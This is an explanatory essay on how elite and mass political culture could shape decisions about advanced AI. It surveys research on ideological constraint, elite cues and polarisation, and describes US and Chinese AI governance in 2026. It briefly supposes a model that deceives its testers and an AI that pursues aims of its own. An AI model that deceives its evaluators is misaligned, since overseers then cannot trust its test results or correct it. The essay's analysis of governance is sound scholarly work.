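# Elite and Mass Political Culture in Decisions About Advanced AI

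## What do elite and mass political culture mean, and which AI decisions could they shape?

Political culture is the values, beliefs and habits about politics that a group shares. Political scientists distinguish the culture of the elite from that of the mass public. The elite are people whose positions give them direct influence over major decisions, such as legislators, senior officials, company heads, large donors and leading experts. The mass public is everyone else in a political community, and it influences decisions mainly through votes, polls, purchases and protest.

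The distinction is relevant to advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most skilled work at least as well as people, with large effects on power and wealth. A small number of people in companies and governments make the main decisions about how it develops. Those decisions could reflect their own values or those of the wider public. Whose values they reflect matters only if the two differ and the public's values have some way of influencing the people who decide.

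### Elites and publics

The political scientist Lucian Pye gave a standard account of the concept in the 1960s, in the encyclopedia entry *Political Culture*. Pye argued that every national political culture contains an elite subculture and a mass subculture, because people responsible for decisions see politics differently from people who watch or occasionally take part. Pye thought the relationship between the two determined, among other things, how much freedom leaders have, what makes a government legitimate and whether power changes hands peacefully. Pye also warned that mass subcultures are rarely uniform. They are divided by region, class, ethnicity and how closely people follow politics.

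Elites are not uniform either. A general, a senator and the head of an AI company all count as elite, and they may want different things from the same model. An engineer who drafts the principles for a system with a hundred million users belongs to the elite on that question, even without holding office. Even elites at the same event can disagree about what it achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that when six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the job as done. So the answer to "elites or the public?" will often depend on which elite makes the decision.

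Scholars have long disagreed about how to measure political culture. Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed five countries for *The Civic Culture* (1963) and sorted them by how citizens related to politics. They classed Italians and Mexicans as relatively "parochial", with little interest in politics as a separate sphere; Germans as "subjects", aware of government but passive; and Americans and Britons as "participants". According to a later companion entry to Pye's, critics objected that such surveys capture individual psychology, whereas culture consists of meanings people share. Pye worried that scholars would use political culture as a "missing link" to explain whatever they could not explain otherwise.

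Both complaints apply to AI. A survey can show what an executive tells an interviewer, but it is a poor guide to the unspoken rules of the executive's company. It is also circular to infer a leader's values from a decision and then use those values to explain the decision. Evidence of the leader's values has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier statements, donations, or behavior in comparable cases.

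### The decisions and who holds them

Six kinds of decision matter most. The table lists who has formal authority over each, though they do not always have the most influence.

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What to train and release | Company executives and boards | Company executives, subject to regulators' checks on public services |
| What values a model has | Company executives and staff | Company staff, within content rules from the party and state |
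| Military use | The president and the Department of War; Congress through law and budgets | The Central Military Commission, which the party leader chairs |
| Regulation | Congress, state legislatures and federal agencies; the president by executive order | The National People's Congress, the State Council (the cabinet) and its ministries |
| International agreements | The president negotiates; a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate | The State Council negotiates; the congress's Standing Committee ratifies major treaties |
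| Response to an emergency | The president, using powers from the Constitution and Congress; companies can shut down their own systems | The State Council and the Standing Committee |

In the United States the companies hold the first two decisions largely because nobody has taken them away. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a process for the government to examine powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing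 Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), concluded that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers keep control of its timing. The firm added that the voluntary terms could become part of procurement standards and contracts, which would give the government leverage as a customer that it lacks as a regulator.

Congress could change this, but it has passed little. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected federal AI bills, had one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. State legislatures have been more active, but federal law may soon limit them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's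 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The closest thing to a central authority within the executive branch is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026 and named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named at the launch were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump promised that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies. This gives the public some way to express its views but no power to decide. Trump had not specified the task force's powers at the launch, so it was unclear what it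 could decide, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. By December it had agreed with the six companies on dates for hiring outside auditors and forming safety teams, though Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remained voluntary.

China's arrangement looks similar in the laboratory, where company staff choose what to train, but differs at release. Under rules in force since 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The constitution assigns lawmaking and treaties to state bodies above the regulators, but the Communist Party's top leadership directs those bodies. Fewer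 people could therefore settle a question, if they chose to, than the right-hand column of the table suggests.

### Why the values of decision-makers could matter more

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for paying more attention to political leaders' values now than in the past. It starts from the premise that most suffering and death to date has come from disease, hunger and accident, which nobody intended. As technology improves, people gain control over those causes, and the suffering and death that remain depend increasingly on what powerful people want.

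A ruler who wanted to do great harm has so far needed control of a state, which depends on soldiers, clerks and police who may stall or refuse to help. An AI able to do their work would remove that check. Althaus and colleagues argue that one person or a small group controlling a sufficiently capable system could do damage that once required a government.

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal, the person or body it serves, wants it to do. Much AI safety research aims for intent alignment because an AI that pursues aims of its own could be catastrophic. But "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia," as the essay puts it, so even if this research succeeds, the outcome will still depend on what the principal wants.

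Instead of building an AI that simply obeys its principal, developers could build one that serves what the principal would want after learning more and reflecting longer. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would help much in the worst cases. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions and then acquires a superintelligent AI. Asked what kind of person he would like to be, he might well answer "more devout" rather than "more open to evidence", and an AI that idealized his preferences would act on that answer. Another proposal is to align the AI with a written set of principles instead of with any user, as Anthropic does with the document it calls a constitution. This seems safer, as Althaus and colleagues acknowledge, but someone still has to write the principles, and a different author could have chosen a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

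The gravest concern is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and can no longer be revised. So far, death has limited how long any dictator could rule. Stalin and Mao both held power until they died, but China's leaders then abandoned much of what Mao had stood for. AI could make such reversals less likely. Automated surveillance and propaganda would make internal opposition harder, and Althaus and colleagues also suggest that life extension or the emulation of brains on computers could let a ruler govern indefinitely. Lock-in would be bad even under well-meaning rulers, because it would preserve their mistakes too.

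The argument assumes that alignment works and that control ends up in few hands. If alignment fails, the AI's behavior may reflect nobody's values, elite or popular. Concentrated control is far from certain. The forecasting community Metaculus, which the essay cites, gave a 74% chance that transformative AI will be spread among several powers. Dogmatic rulers may also fall behind by insisting that their AIs share their errors. The concern remains, but a decision-maker's values matter more when AI systems reliably follow their principals and when there are few principals, both of which can be observed along the way.

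### Ideological fanaticism

Some values would be much worse to entrench than others. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features that reinforce one another:

- Dogmatic certainty, both about facts and about morality. The fanatic has found an infallible authority, whether a scripture, a party or a leader, and regards doubt as wicked.
- Hatred of an out-group. Humanity consists of a sacred "us" and an irredeemable "them", and compromise with the enemy is betrayal.
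- Readiness to use any means, including mass violence, since victory will redeem the world.

The danger is greatest when all three are strong. A Nazi who held his beliefs tentatively could be argued out of them, and someone who hates but is unwilling to use violence does not act on that hatred. Strong conviction alone is also not enough to make someone dangerous. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for the time, but he built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

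The essay attributes eight of the ten worst episodes of mass killing since 1800 at least partly to fanaticism, including the Taiping Rebellion and the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The writers acknowledge that they are not historians and that the classification involves many judgment calls. The two exceptions are the atrocities in King Leopold's Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers. Among people who run AI companies and security agencies, commercial greed and national rivalry are at least as easy to imagine as holy war, so an elite without fanatics would be safer but could still be dangerous.

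Under this definition, both leaders and followers can be fanatics. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their views years before they took power, so high office did not create those views. Their followers included true believers, careerists and many ordinary people who wanted meaning and certainty in chaotic times. The essay very roughly estimates that 6 to 12% of the world's population might qualify as fanatics today. That share matters for AI only if something connects those people to the six decisions in the table.

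### How public values could reach a decision

There are three plausible connections between mass culture and a decision about AI, and each has its own weak point.

Selection is the most familiar way for the public's outlook to influence decisions. Voters choose presidents and legislators, who appoint officials, so the people at the top may share the public's outlook or at least have promised to act on it. But no electorate chooses the head of an AI company. Customers and investors exert some pressure, but customers choose products and investors seek returns. China holds no competitive national elections. Where elections exist, voters may choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI and get that candidate's AI policy as well.

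Leaders may also fear the public's reaction. A president worries about the next election, a chief executive about boycotts and hostile legislation, and a party secretary about unrest. Unlike selection, this fear can operate in an autocracy, and it affects even leaders who privately despise what the public believes. But it requires that people find out in time. The public sees the release of a consumer product within hours, but may not learn of a decision about which model to train next, or the result of a classified test at the National Security Agency, until it is too late to object.

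Upbringing is the least direct connection and probably the hardest to measure. In Pye's account, children first absorb the general culture and then learn about politics in particular, and people recruited into political roles go through a further stage. Pye argued that in most stable democracies, future leaders pass through the mass culture before they join the elite, and so can still appreciate what ordinary citizens value. In many traditional societies, future leaders attend different schools from ordinary citizens and lead separate lives from the start. An executive who decides what a model should say about death or God may therefore be drawing on a childhood in Ohio or Hangzhou, with no voter or lobbyist involved. Pye did not think growing up in the mass culture guaranteed sympathy for it, because some people who rise from it come to resent it as backward.

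In the direct route, unlike these three, elites act on their own values, such as the convictions of a profession, the ideology of a party, or the ambitions of a founder. These values don't have to come from the public. This route is strongest where there is high insulation, the degree to which decision-makers can act without regard to public opinion.

In practice the routes overlap, and a decision that matches public opinion is weak evidence of public influence, since leaders may have shaped that opinion. But each route should produce a different pattern. If selection matters, policy should shift when elections replace the people in charge. If fear matters, the same people should change course when polls move, and more so on visible questions than on secret ones. If upbringing matters, leaders should resemble the society that raised them, even on questions nobody is watching. If elites act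 on their own values, decisions should depart from public opinion toward their own group's beliefs. That departure should be widest for decisions the public neither sees nor votes on, such as what a company trains and which principles it writes into a model.

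## Are political elites more ideologically consistent than the public?

Political elites are more ideologically consistent than the public, at least in the United States, where most of the research comes from. A member of Congress who opposes new welfare programs will probably also favor tough policing and traditional social values. An ordinary voter's opinion on welfare predicts their opinion on policing much less well. Political scientists call this predictability ideological constraint.

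Ideological consistency matters here because an elite that is free to follow its own values is easier to predict if those values come in familiar combinations. But the evidence does not support treating consistency as a sign of extremism or careful reasoning.

### Converse's comparison of candidates and voters

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, distinguished two kinds of constraint. Static constraint is how well one of a person's views predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is how likely a change in one view is to cause changes in others. Converse had data only on the static kind.

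The data came from 1958, when candidates for Congress and a national sample of the electorate answered similar questions. Four were about domestic policy: employment, federal aid to education, federal housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing. Three were about foreign policy: economic aid, military commitments abroad, and isolationism. Converse calculated a coefficient of association for each pair of questions. A coefficient of 0 means one answer doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. The table gives the averages, ignoring plus and minus signs.

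| Pair of views | Congressional candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Two foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| An issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

When two candidates differ on both housing and education, one could guess that the candidate who more strongly supports federal housing also more strongly supports federal aid to education. The coefficient is the share of such guesses that are right minus the share that are wrong. At .53, the guess is right about 77% of the time. For two voters, at .23, it is right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

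The candidates' views on domestic issues predicted their views on foreign policy (.25) slightly better than the public's views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another (.23). Among the public, party preference was almost unrelated to views on the issues.

Converse thought elites were more consistent because they had learned "what goes with what", not simply because they were more logical. Political beliefs rarely follow from one another in any strict sense. The Shakers and the Amish both withdrew from the world and dressed plainly, but the Amish distrusted machinery, while the Shakers loved labor-saving inventions and built an early washing machine. In Converse's account, a tiny number of people combine ideas into a package, and others learn it from them. People who follow politics closely learn the whole package, and most people learn only small parts of it. By his estimate,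 only 17% of Americans broadly understood the difference between liberals and conservatives, and 37% were entirely vague about it. Many of the rest thought it was about whether the government spends money or saves it.

The one striking exception was a pair of questions on school desegregation and on fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing, where the coefficient was .57 for the public and .31 for the candidates. Converse expected the public to be more consistent than elites on questions about a visible social group, because people could answer all of them from their feelings about that group. This was the only such pair in the survey. The comparison is imperfect because the candidates' version of the schools question also mentioned federal aid, which some of them opposed for other reasons.

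### Does survey error hide a consistent public?

Random error in survey answers makes people look less consistent than they are. Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents among the causes. If people's real views on two issues correlate at .60, but half of the variation in the answers to each question is random error, the answers will correlate at only .30.

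Christopher Achen made an early version of this argument in 1975. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, so that random errors would cancel out. The averages were well structured and stable, and with enough questions their stability could approach that of party identification. They also explained presidential votes much better than single questions did. This is good evidence that many voters have real opinions about areas such as the economy, but it does not show that a voter's opinions about the economy predict the same voter's opinions about abortion.

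Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, tested the objection by asking 515 people the same questions on 12 issues twice, some weeks apart. If noise were hiding a consistent ideology, it should weaken the correlation between a person's two answers to the same question about as much as the correlation between answers to different questions. The correlation averaged .56 for the same issue and only .13 for different issues. If .56 is the reliability of a typical question, removing the noise would raise the correlation between issues only to about .23. Broockman also points out that Achen's own corrected correlations between separate policy areas were usually low.

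The public seems to have become more consistent since Converse's time, though probably not by much. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery, 2015) argues that the public's incoherence has been overstated. But *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) cites research in which only the most politically interested and active citizens had become more consistent. It also cites an estimate by Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold constrained opinions.

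Elites are still much more ideologically consistent than the public. In Coppock and Green's own surveys, answers to questions from different policy areas correlated at .22 on average among elites, and at .06 and .00 in two samples of the public. These figures are not directly comparable with Converse's, because the statistic and the issues were different. Broockman found a similar gap using another method. A single left-right dimension accounted for about 90% of the variation in state legislators' answers and about 59% in the public's.

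### Changing one view without moving the others

If an ideology ties a person's views together, persuading that person on one issue should also shift their related views. Coppock and Green tested this with newspaper opinion pieces. The elite sample was 2,181 congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Two online samples, of about 3,000 and 2,500 people, represented the public. Each person read either nothing or one of four libertarian articles, on transport infrastructure, a flat tax, veterans' health care or Wall Street. Everyone then answered questions on all four topics. All four articles attacked government waste or interference in markets, so a reader persuaded by the transport article had some reason to reconsider veterans' health care.

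The articles moved elite readers toward the writer's position on the article's topic by an average of .22 standard deviations, and moved the two public samples by .42 and about .25. On the other three topics, the average shift was .01 among elites and no more than .02 in either direction among the public. The elite result is less certain than the public ones, and the data cannot rule out an average shift among elites on those topics of up to about a quarter of the direct effect.

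Coppock and Green also tested more closely connected issues, but only on the public. In one experiment, some people saw a question about whether employers "who have deeply held religious convictions" should be able to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, while others saw the question without those words. The extra words made people more willing to allow discrimination, but not more sympathetic to local officials with religious objections to issuing same-sex marriage licenses. In another experiment, a graph that made income inequality appear to rise steeply convinced many people that it had increased, but had little effect on how fair they thought the economic system was.

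Coppock and Green accept that these experiments may have mostly moved people who had no ideology to begin with, while the real ideologues held firm on everything. The inequality graph partly answers this concern. It raised by about 25 percentage points the share of people who believed that inequality had grown, which is too many people to dismiss as an unusually pliable few.

The results do not explain how elites came to hold consistent views if they do not carry lessons from one issue to the next. Coppock and Green suspect that other people keep elites' views consistent. They found members of the public who had contradicted themselves, for example by asking for a smaller government and more spending on education. They pointed out the contradiction to a random half of this group, then asked everyone in it about five other kinds of spending. Among supporters of small government, those who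 were told of their contradiction wanted less spending than those who were not, by about .15 to .17 on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five). The group had too few supporters of large government for a clear result.

Politicians face this kind of correction constantly, from party leaders, interest groups and commentators. Coppock and Green did not test its effect on elites, so their explanation of elite consistency remains a hypothesis. If it is right, consistency depends partly on other people pointing out contradictions. A senator who breaks with the party in a public vote will soon be criticized for it. An executive deciding how to train a model, or an official reading a classified test result, has far fewer potential critics and might be less predictable than the same person would be in Congress.

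### Do elites want different things?

Elites could be more ideologically consistent than the public and still want much the same things or react to events in much the same way. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer examined both possibilities in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022).

Kertzer first collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. These gave 162 comparisons of how strongly the two groups reacted to the same treatment. The reactions differed significantly in 39 of them. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, and only 19 (12%) remained after a correction for this.

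Kertzer compared the foreign policy attitudes of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from .38 in 2016 to .80 in 1986. Adjusting for demographic differences between the groups raised the range to .76 to .90. Much of the gap therefore reflects the kind of people who become elites. The political scientist Anton Peez gives education, age and income as examples of these "mundane" differences.

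Even if demographic differences explain the gap between elites and the public, the gap remains in practice because a president's advisers are not demographically representative. If highly educated people see foreign policy differently, so will the highly educated officials who run a government. A high correlation between elite and public opinion also leaves room for large disagreements. If elites were 20 points more supportive than the public of every foreign commitment, the two groups would still rank the commitments in the same order and the correlation would be perfect.

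Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked both findings in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They dropped 23 of the experimental comparisons, including placebo tests and nonpolitical questions, and combined others that were very similar. Of the 90 that remained, 21 (23%) showed a significant difference after correction. The average size of the differences hardly changed, so they judged that Kertzer's result held.

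Their more serious reservation was that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. An experiment that affects neither group will make them look alike even if they think very differently. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, 19 showed a significant difference between elites and the public. That proportion is probably too high, because selecting treatments with large effects on elites includes some whose effects were large by chance. Still, it leaves open whether elites and the public respond to events in the same way.

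Kertzer's finding about attitudes held up better. In the experiments' control groups, Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of .87 between elite and public answers, without adjusting for demographics and on topics beyond foreign policy. This is compatible with Converse's result, because average opinion in the two groups can be similar on each issue even if a typical legislator's opinions are consistent with one another and a typical voter's are not.

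### Consistent, extreme and fanatical

Broockman argues that researchers often confuse consistency with extremity. On a scale from 1 (far left) to 7 (far right), the typical Democratic position might be 3 and the typical Republican position 5. A legislator who answers 5 on both health care and immigration is consistently conservative, but in the mainstream on both issues. A voter who answers 1 on health care and 7 on immigration might want to abolish private insurance and deport every unauthorized immigrant, yet the voter's average is 4, the center of the scale. Many studies record only which side a person takes on each issue, so they would class the legislator as an extremist and the voter as a moderate.

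Broockman used this scale to ask the public and a group of sitting state legislators about 12 issues. On a typical issue, about 45% of the public chose a position more extreme than either party's. Legislators were slightly less likely to do so, and mostly chose one party's standard position. In each group, 18% chose the midpoint. Members of the public who knew more about politics were more consistent and less likely to hold extreme views.

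The legislators were volunteers, so they may not have been typical. Broockman was interested in the positions they took in public, which may be less extreme than their private beliefs, and those beliefs would matter more for decisions made in secret. "Extreme" here means only far from what the two parties were proposing at the time, so an extreme position can later become widely accepted, as votes for women did.

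Fanaticism differs from consistency and extremism because it also involves hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any means. An economist who wants to abolish income tax, public schools and border controls, and derives these views from one principle, is consistent and extreme, but is not a fanatic if they argue for them in journals and accept losing the vote. Lenin was consistent, extreme and fanatical, because he had a worked-out doctrine, wanted to overturn the whole social order and was willing to use terror to do it.

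A person can also be a fanatic with hardly any ideology in Converse's sense. Someone who would kill to rid a country of a minority may have opinions about taxes and foreign aid that don't fit together. Converse's result on race suggests how this could happen. Feelings about a group can organize the opinions of people to whom abstract principles mean little. Those feelings may be sympathetic, but hostile ones could make people consistent in their views of that group, where consistency is most dangerous. So the public's low average constraint does not protect against fanaticism.

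### How a consistent elite might use power

Ideological consistency makes elites easier to predict on questions where political parties already offer a package of positions. It also makes them more likely to share mistakes, because officials who accept the same package will all be wrong wherever it is wrong. If a few such people controlled advanced AI, their errors would be less likely to cancel out than those of voters with mixed views, and replacing them with their opponents could reverse many policies at once.

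A politician's position on a new issue should be harder to predict from their other views. Converse thought that people learn from others which positions belong together, and this takes time. The Great American AI Act has sponsors in both parties, which suggests that American politicians have not fully settled which views on AI are liberal or conservative. Until they do, a senator's record on taxes may be a poor guide to their position on licensing AI models. Coppock and Green's results also suggest that persuading an official that a model can deceive its testers, for example, would not automatically change the official's mind about using that model in weapons, and that someone would probably have to argue that the deception matters for that decision.

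Ideological consistency offers little reassurance that an elite would accept limits on its power. A politician can have consistent views on housing and foreign aid and still refuse to leave office. In five experiments, the political scientist Curtis Bram found that politicians and the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power, and that committed ideologues were among the most willing.

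## Do political leaders polarize the public, or does the public polarize its leaders?

In the United States, polarization has spread more often from political leaders to the public than the other way around. Congress split along party lines before voters did, and in experiments many people come to support a policy once they learn their party's leader supports it. But voters sometimes refuse to follow their leaders, and on some issues politicians changed position only after the public did.

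The answer affects how much public opinion can restrain decisions about AI. A president has less reason to fear voters' reaction to an AI policy if he can change what they think of it.

### From leaders' messages to voters' opinions

The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of how leaders shape opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). It has three steps:

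1. People receive messages about politics, which come mostly from politicians, officials, journalists and experts. People who pay more attention receive more of them.
2. They accept or reject each message. They tend to reject messages that conflict with their values or party loyalty, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. An elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader or party, often alerts them to it.
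3. When a pollster asks a question, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind, usually the recent ones.

Suppose attentive people hear 80% of messages and inattentive people hear 20%. If leaders of both parties support a policy and send out ten messages in its favor, attentive people hear eight and inattentive people hear two. Nobody has a partisan reason to reject the messages, so among both Democrats and Republicans, more attentive people are more likely to support the policy.

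Now suppose the parties split and each sends out ten messages. An attentive Democrat hears eight from each side, recognizes which party sent each one, and might accept seven Democratic messages and one Republican one. An attentive Republican does the reverse. An inattentive Democrat hears two from each side, doesn't notice who sent them, and accepts all four, so the answer this person gives when asked for an opinion depends on which message comes to mind. The division among leaders has spread to voters who follow politics closely, while the rest still have mixed views.

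Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties supported American policy, the most attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than the inattentive did. By 1970 leaders had divided, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives mostly had not.

### Congress divided before voters did

Political scientists mostly measure how far apart the parties in Congress are with roll-call scores, which they calculate from recorded votes. The best-known version, by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, places each member on a line from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), so that members who usually vote together are close together. Scores from different Congresses can be compared because some members serve for many years. According to the Pew Research Center, the average House Democrat moved from −0.31 in 1971–72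 to −0.38 in 2021–22, and the average House Republican from 0.25 to 0.51, so the gap grew from 0.56 to 0.89.

These scores measure votes, and beliefs only indirectly. Party leaders choose which bills reach a vote and press members to vote with the party, so some of the gap reflects better coordination.

Marc Hetherington's *Resurgent Mass Partisanship* (2001) found that as the parties in the House moved apart, more Americans saw important differences between them, and party loyalty grew stronger. Matthew Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009) found that after the parties in Congress had separated, liberals increasingly became Democrats and conservatives Republicans, a process called party sorting. In surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, those whose party and ideology came to match had more often changed their ideology to fit their party than the reverse.

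Sorting can divide the parties without making anyone more extreme. If a conservative Democrat and a liberal Republican switch parties, the parties move apart but the country's opinions stay the same.

The order of events suggests that leaders polarized the public, but something else, such as pressure on politicians from activists and donors, could have moved both groups. Voters also contributed directly. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, many conservative white Southerners gradually left the Democratic Party and helped replace conservative Democrats in Congress with Republicans. *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?* (Carsey and Layman, 2006) found that people who cared about an issue and knew where the parties stood on it sometimes changed party to fit their opinion, while people who cared less tended to change their opinion to fit their party.

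### What happens when a leader takes a position

When a voter agrees with a candidate about pensions, the voter may have chosen the candidate because of pensions or copied the candidate's view. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) tries to separate these possibilities using panel studies, which interview the same people before and after an event. One case is the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, and Lenz found little sign that they switched candidates over the issue. He found similar results in other campaigns, though voters did judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy.

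Experiments give clearer evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign who hears the cue. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used Donald Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked them about issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage. One group heard that Trump had taken the liberal position, another heard that he had taken the conservative one, and the third heard nothing about him. For example, some people learned that Trump had supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour before they gave their own view.

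Many people moved toward Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to do so, even when the position was liberal. People who were conservative on principle should have resisted the liberal position.

People who knew little about politics also followed Trump more than others did. This can be reconciled with Zaller's claim that attentive voters are the ones who divide. Inattentive people miss most cues in ordinary life, but the experiment gave everyone a cue, and people who already knew where Trump stood had less to learn from it.

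How far apart the parties seem also affects how much attention people give to arguments. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people arguments about offshore oil drilling and about legal status for immigrants who arrived as children. They varied how strong the arguments were, whether they told people which party was on which side, and whether they described the parties as close together or far apart. People generally sided with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close. When the parties seemed far apart, people sided with their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in their opinion.

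People may answer a survey out of loyalty and not hold the opinion for long, so evidence from real politics is valuable. David Broockman and Daniel Butler persuaded state legislators to send constituents letters with randomly chosen content. A later, seemingly unrelated telephone survey found that voters had often adopted the positions in the letters, including positions the legislators had barely justified. In Denmark, Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same people five times over a period when parties suddenly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues. Supporters' opinions moved immediately and substantially toward the new position.

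One reason people follow political leaders is pressure to be good members of their group. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup asked liberals and conservatives which policies others in their group would expect them to support, and paid $2 for matching the group's most common answer. They also asked for people's own views. People who answered the question about expectations first gave views closer to the group's line. Yet most liberals and most conservatives knowingly disagreed with their group on at least one issue, so some of the inconsistency that Converse found among voters may be deliberate.

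### When voters resist and leaders follow

Bush's plan for Social Security also shows the limits of leadership. After winning reelection, he toured the country in 2005 to promote it, but public support fell, and Congress, which his own party controlled, never voted on it. In August 2021, some of Trump's supporters booed him at his rally in Alabama when he recommended COVID-19 vaccines. Both leaders had a large audience and a clear message, but Bush was proposing to change a program that people relied on, and Trump was contradicting beliefs that many of his supporters already held strongly.

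Information can also weaken the influence of party cues. In experiments published in 2011, John Bullock gave people a substantial description of a health care policy along with the parties' positions on it. The description affected their opinions at least as much as the cues did. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook found that party's influence on views of an energy law depended partly on whether people had been asked to form an accurate opinion. Most voters, however, know few details about most policies and are not asked to form accurate opinions about them.

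Public opinion also tends to move against the party in power. In 1995, Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, because when government spending in an area rises, fewer people want still more of it. More recently, Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after Trump returned to office and restricted it. Among Republicans it fell from 88% to 48%. Many of them probably thought Trump had already done enough, so they had not necessarily turned against him. But their answers would not have changed this way if they were simply imitating Trump.

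National politicians mostly followed public opinion on same-sex marriage. Gallup recorded 27% support in 1996 and 53% in May 2011. Barack Obama, who had opposed it as a candidate in 2008, endorsed it in May 2012. The leaders of the two parties did not start the change, though voters did not start it alone, since campaigners and judges had been pressing the issue for years.

*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) reports that news coverage of a deeply divided public made people's positions on issues more moderate, because they disliked the extremes they saw. The coverage also increased affective polarization, meaning their dislike of the other party.

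Druckman (2013) points out in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness* that researchers who study how leaders respond to public opinion and those who study how it forms have largely ignored each other. Yet both processes can operate on the same issue. For example, a politician may persuade voters to support a position and a few months later be unable to abandon it without angering them.

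There is fairly strong evidence that leaders often decide which side their supporters take, especially when an issue is new or technical and the parties visibly disagree. They have less influence on issues that affect people's daily lives or involve their feelings about social groups. The evidence is weaker on the size of leaders' influence, and none of these studies can establish what share of American polarization they caused.

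### What leaders might do if persuasion became cheap

In Zaller's account, leaders divide the public as a by-product of disagreeing with one another. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) examines when leaders would divide it on purpose. AI can write, test and personalize political messages at low cost, and the paper models what a calculating elite would do as persuasion becomes cheaper.

In the model, a government chooses between two policies in each period. Changing circumstances determine which policy the elite wants, and it cannot be sure which it will want next. The elite gains a benefit, *H*, from getting its preferred policy, but needs the support of at least half the public. It can shift opinion at a cost that rises faster than the size of the shift, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%.

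Suppose the elite gains a benefit of 1 from getting its policy, and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². If 35% already support the policy, the elite must win over another 15% to reach half the public. That costs about 0.56, less than the benefit, so the elite does it. If only 25% support the policy, the cost is about 1.56 and the elite gives up. When only the present matters, the elite will shift at most 20% of the public.

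An elite that looks ahead has a further reason to shift opinion, because it may later want to reverse its policy. If 80% of the public supports today's policy, reversing it later would cost 2.25, which is too much. If the public is evenly split, the elite can choose either policy at almost no cost. Kunievsky proves that a single elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split, and moves it faster when persuasion costs less. He calls this the "polarization pull".

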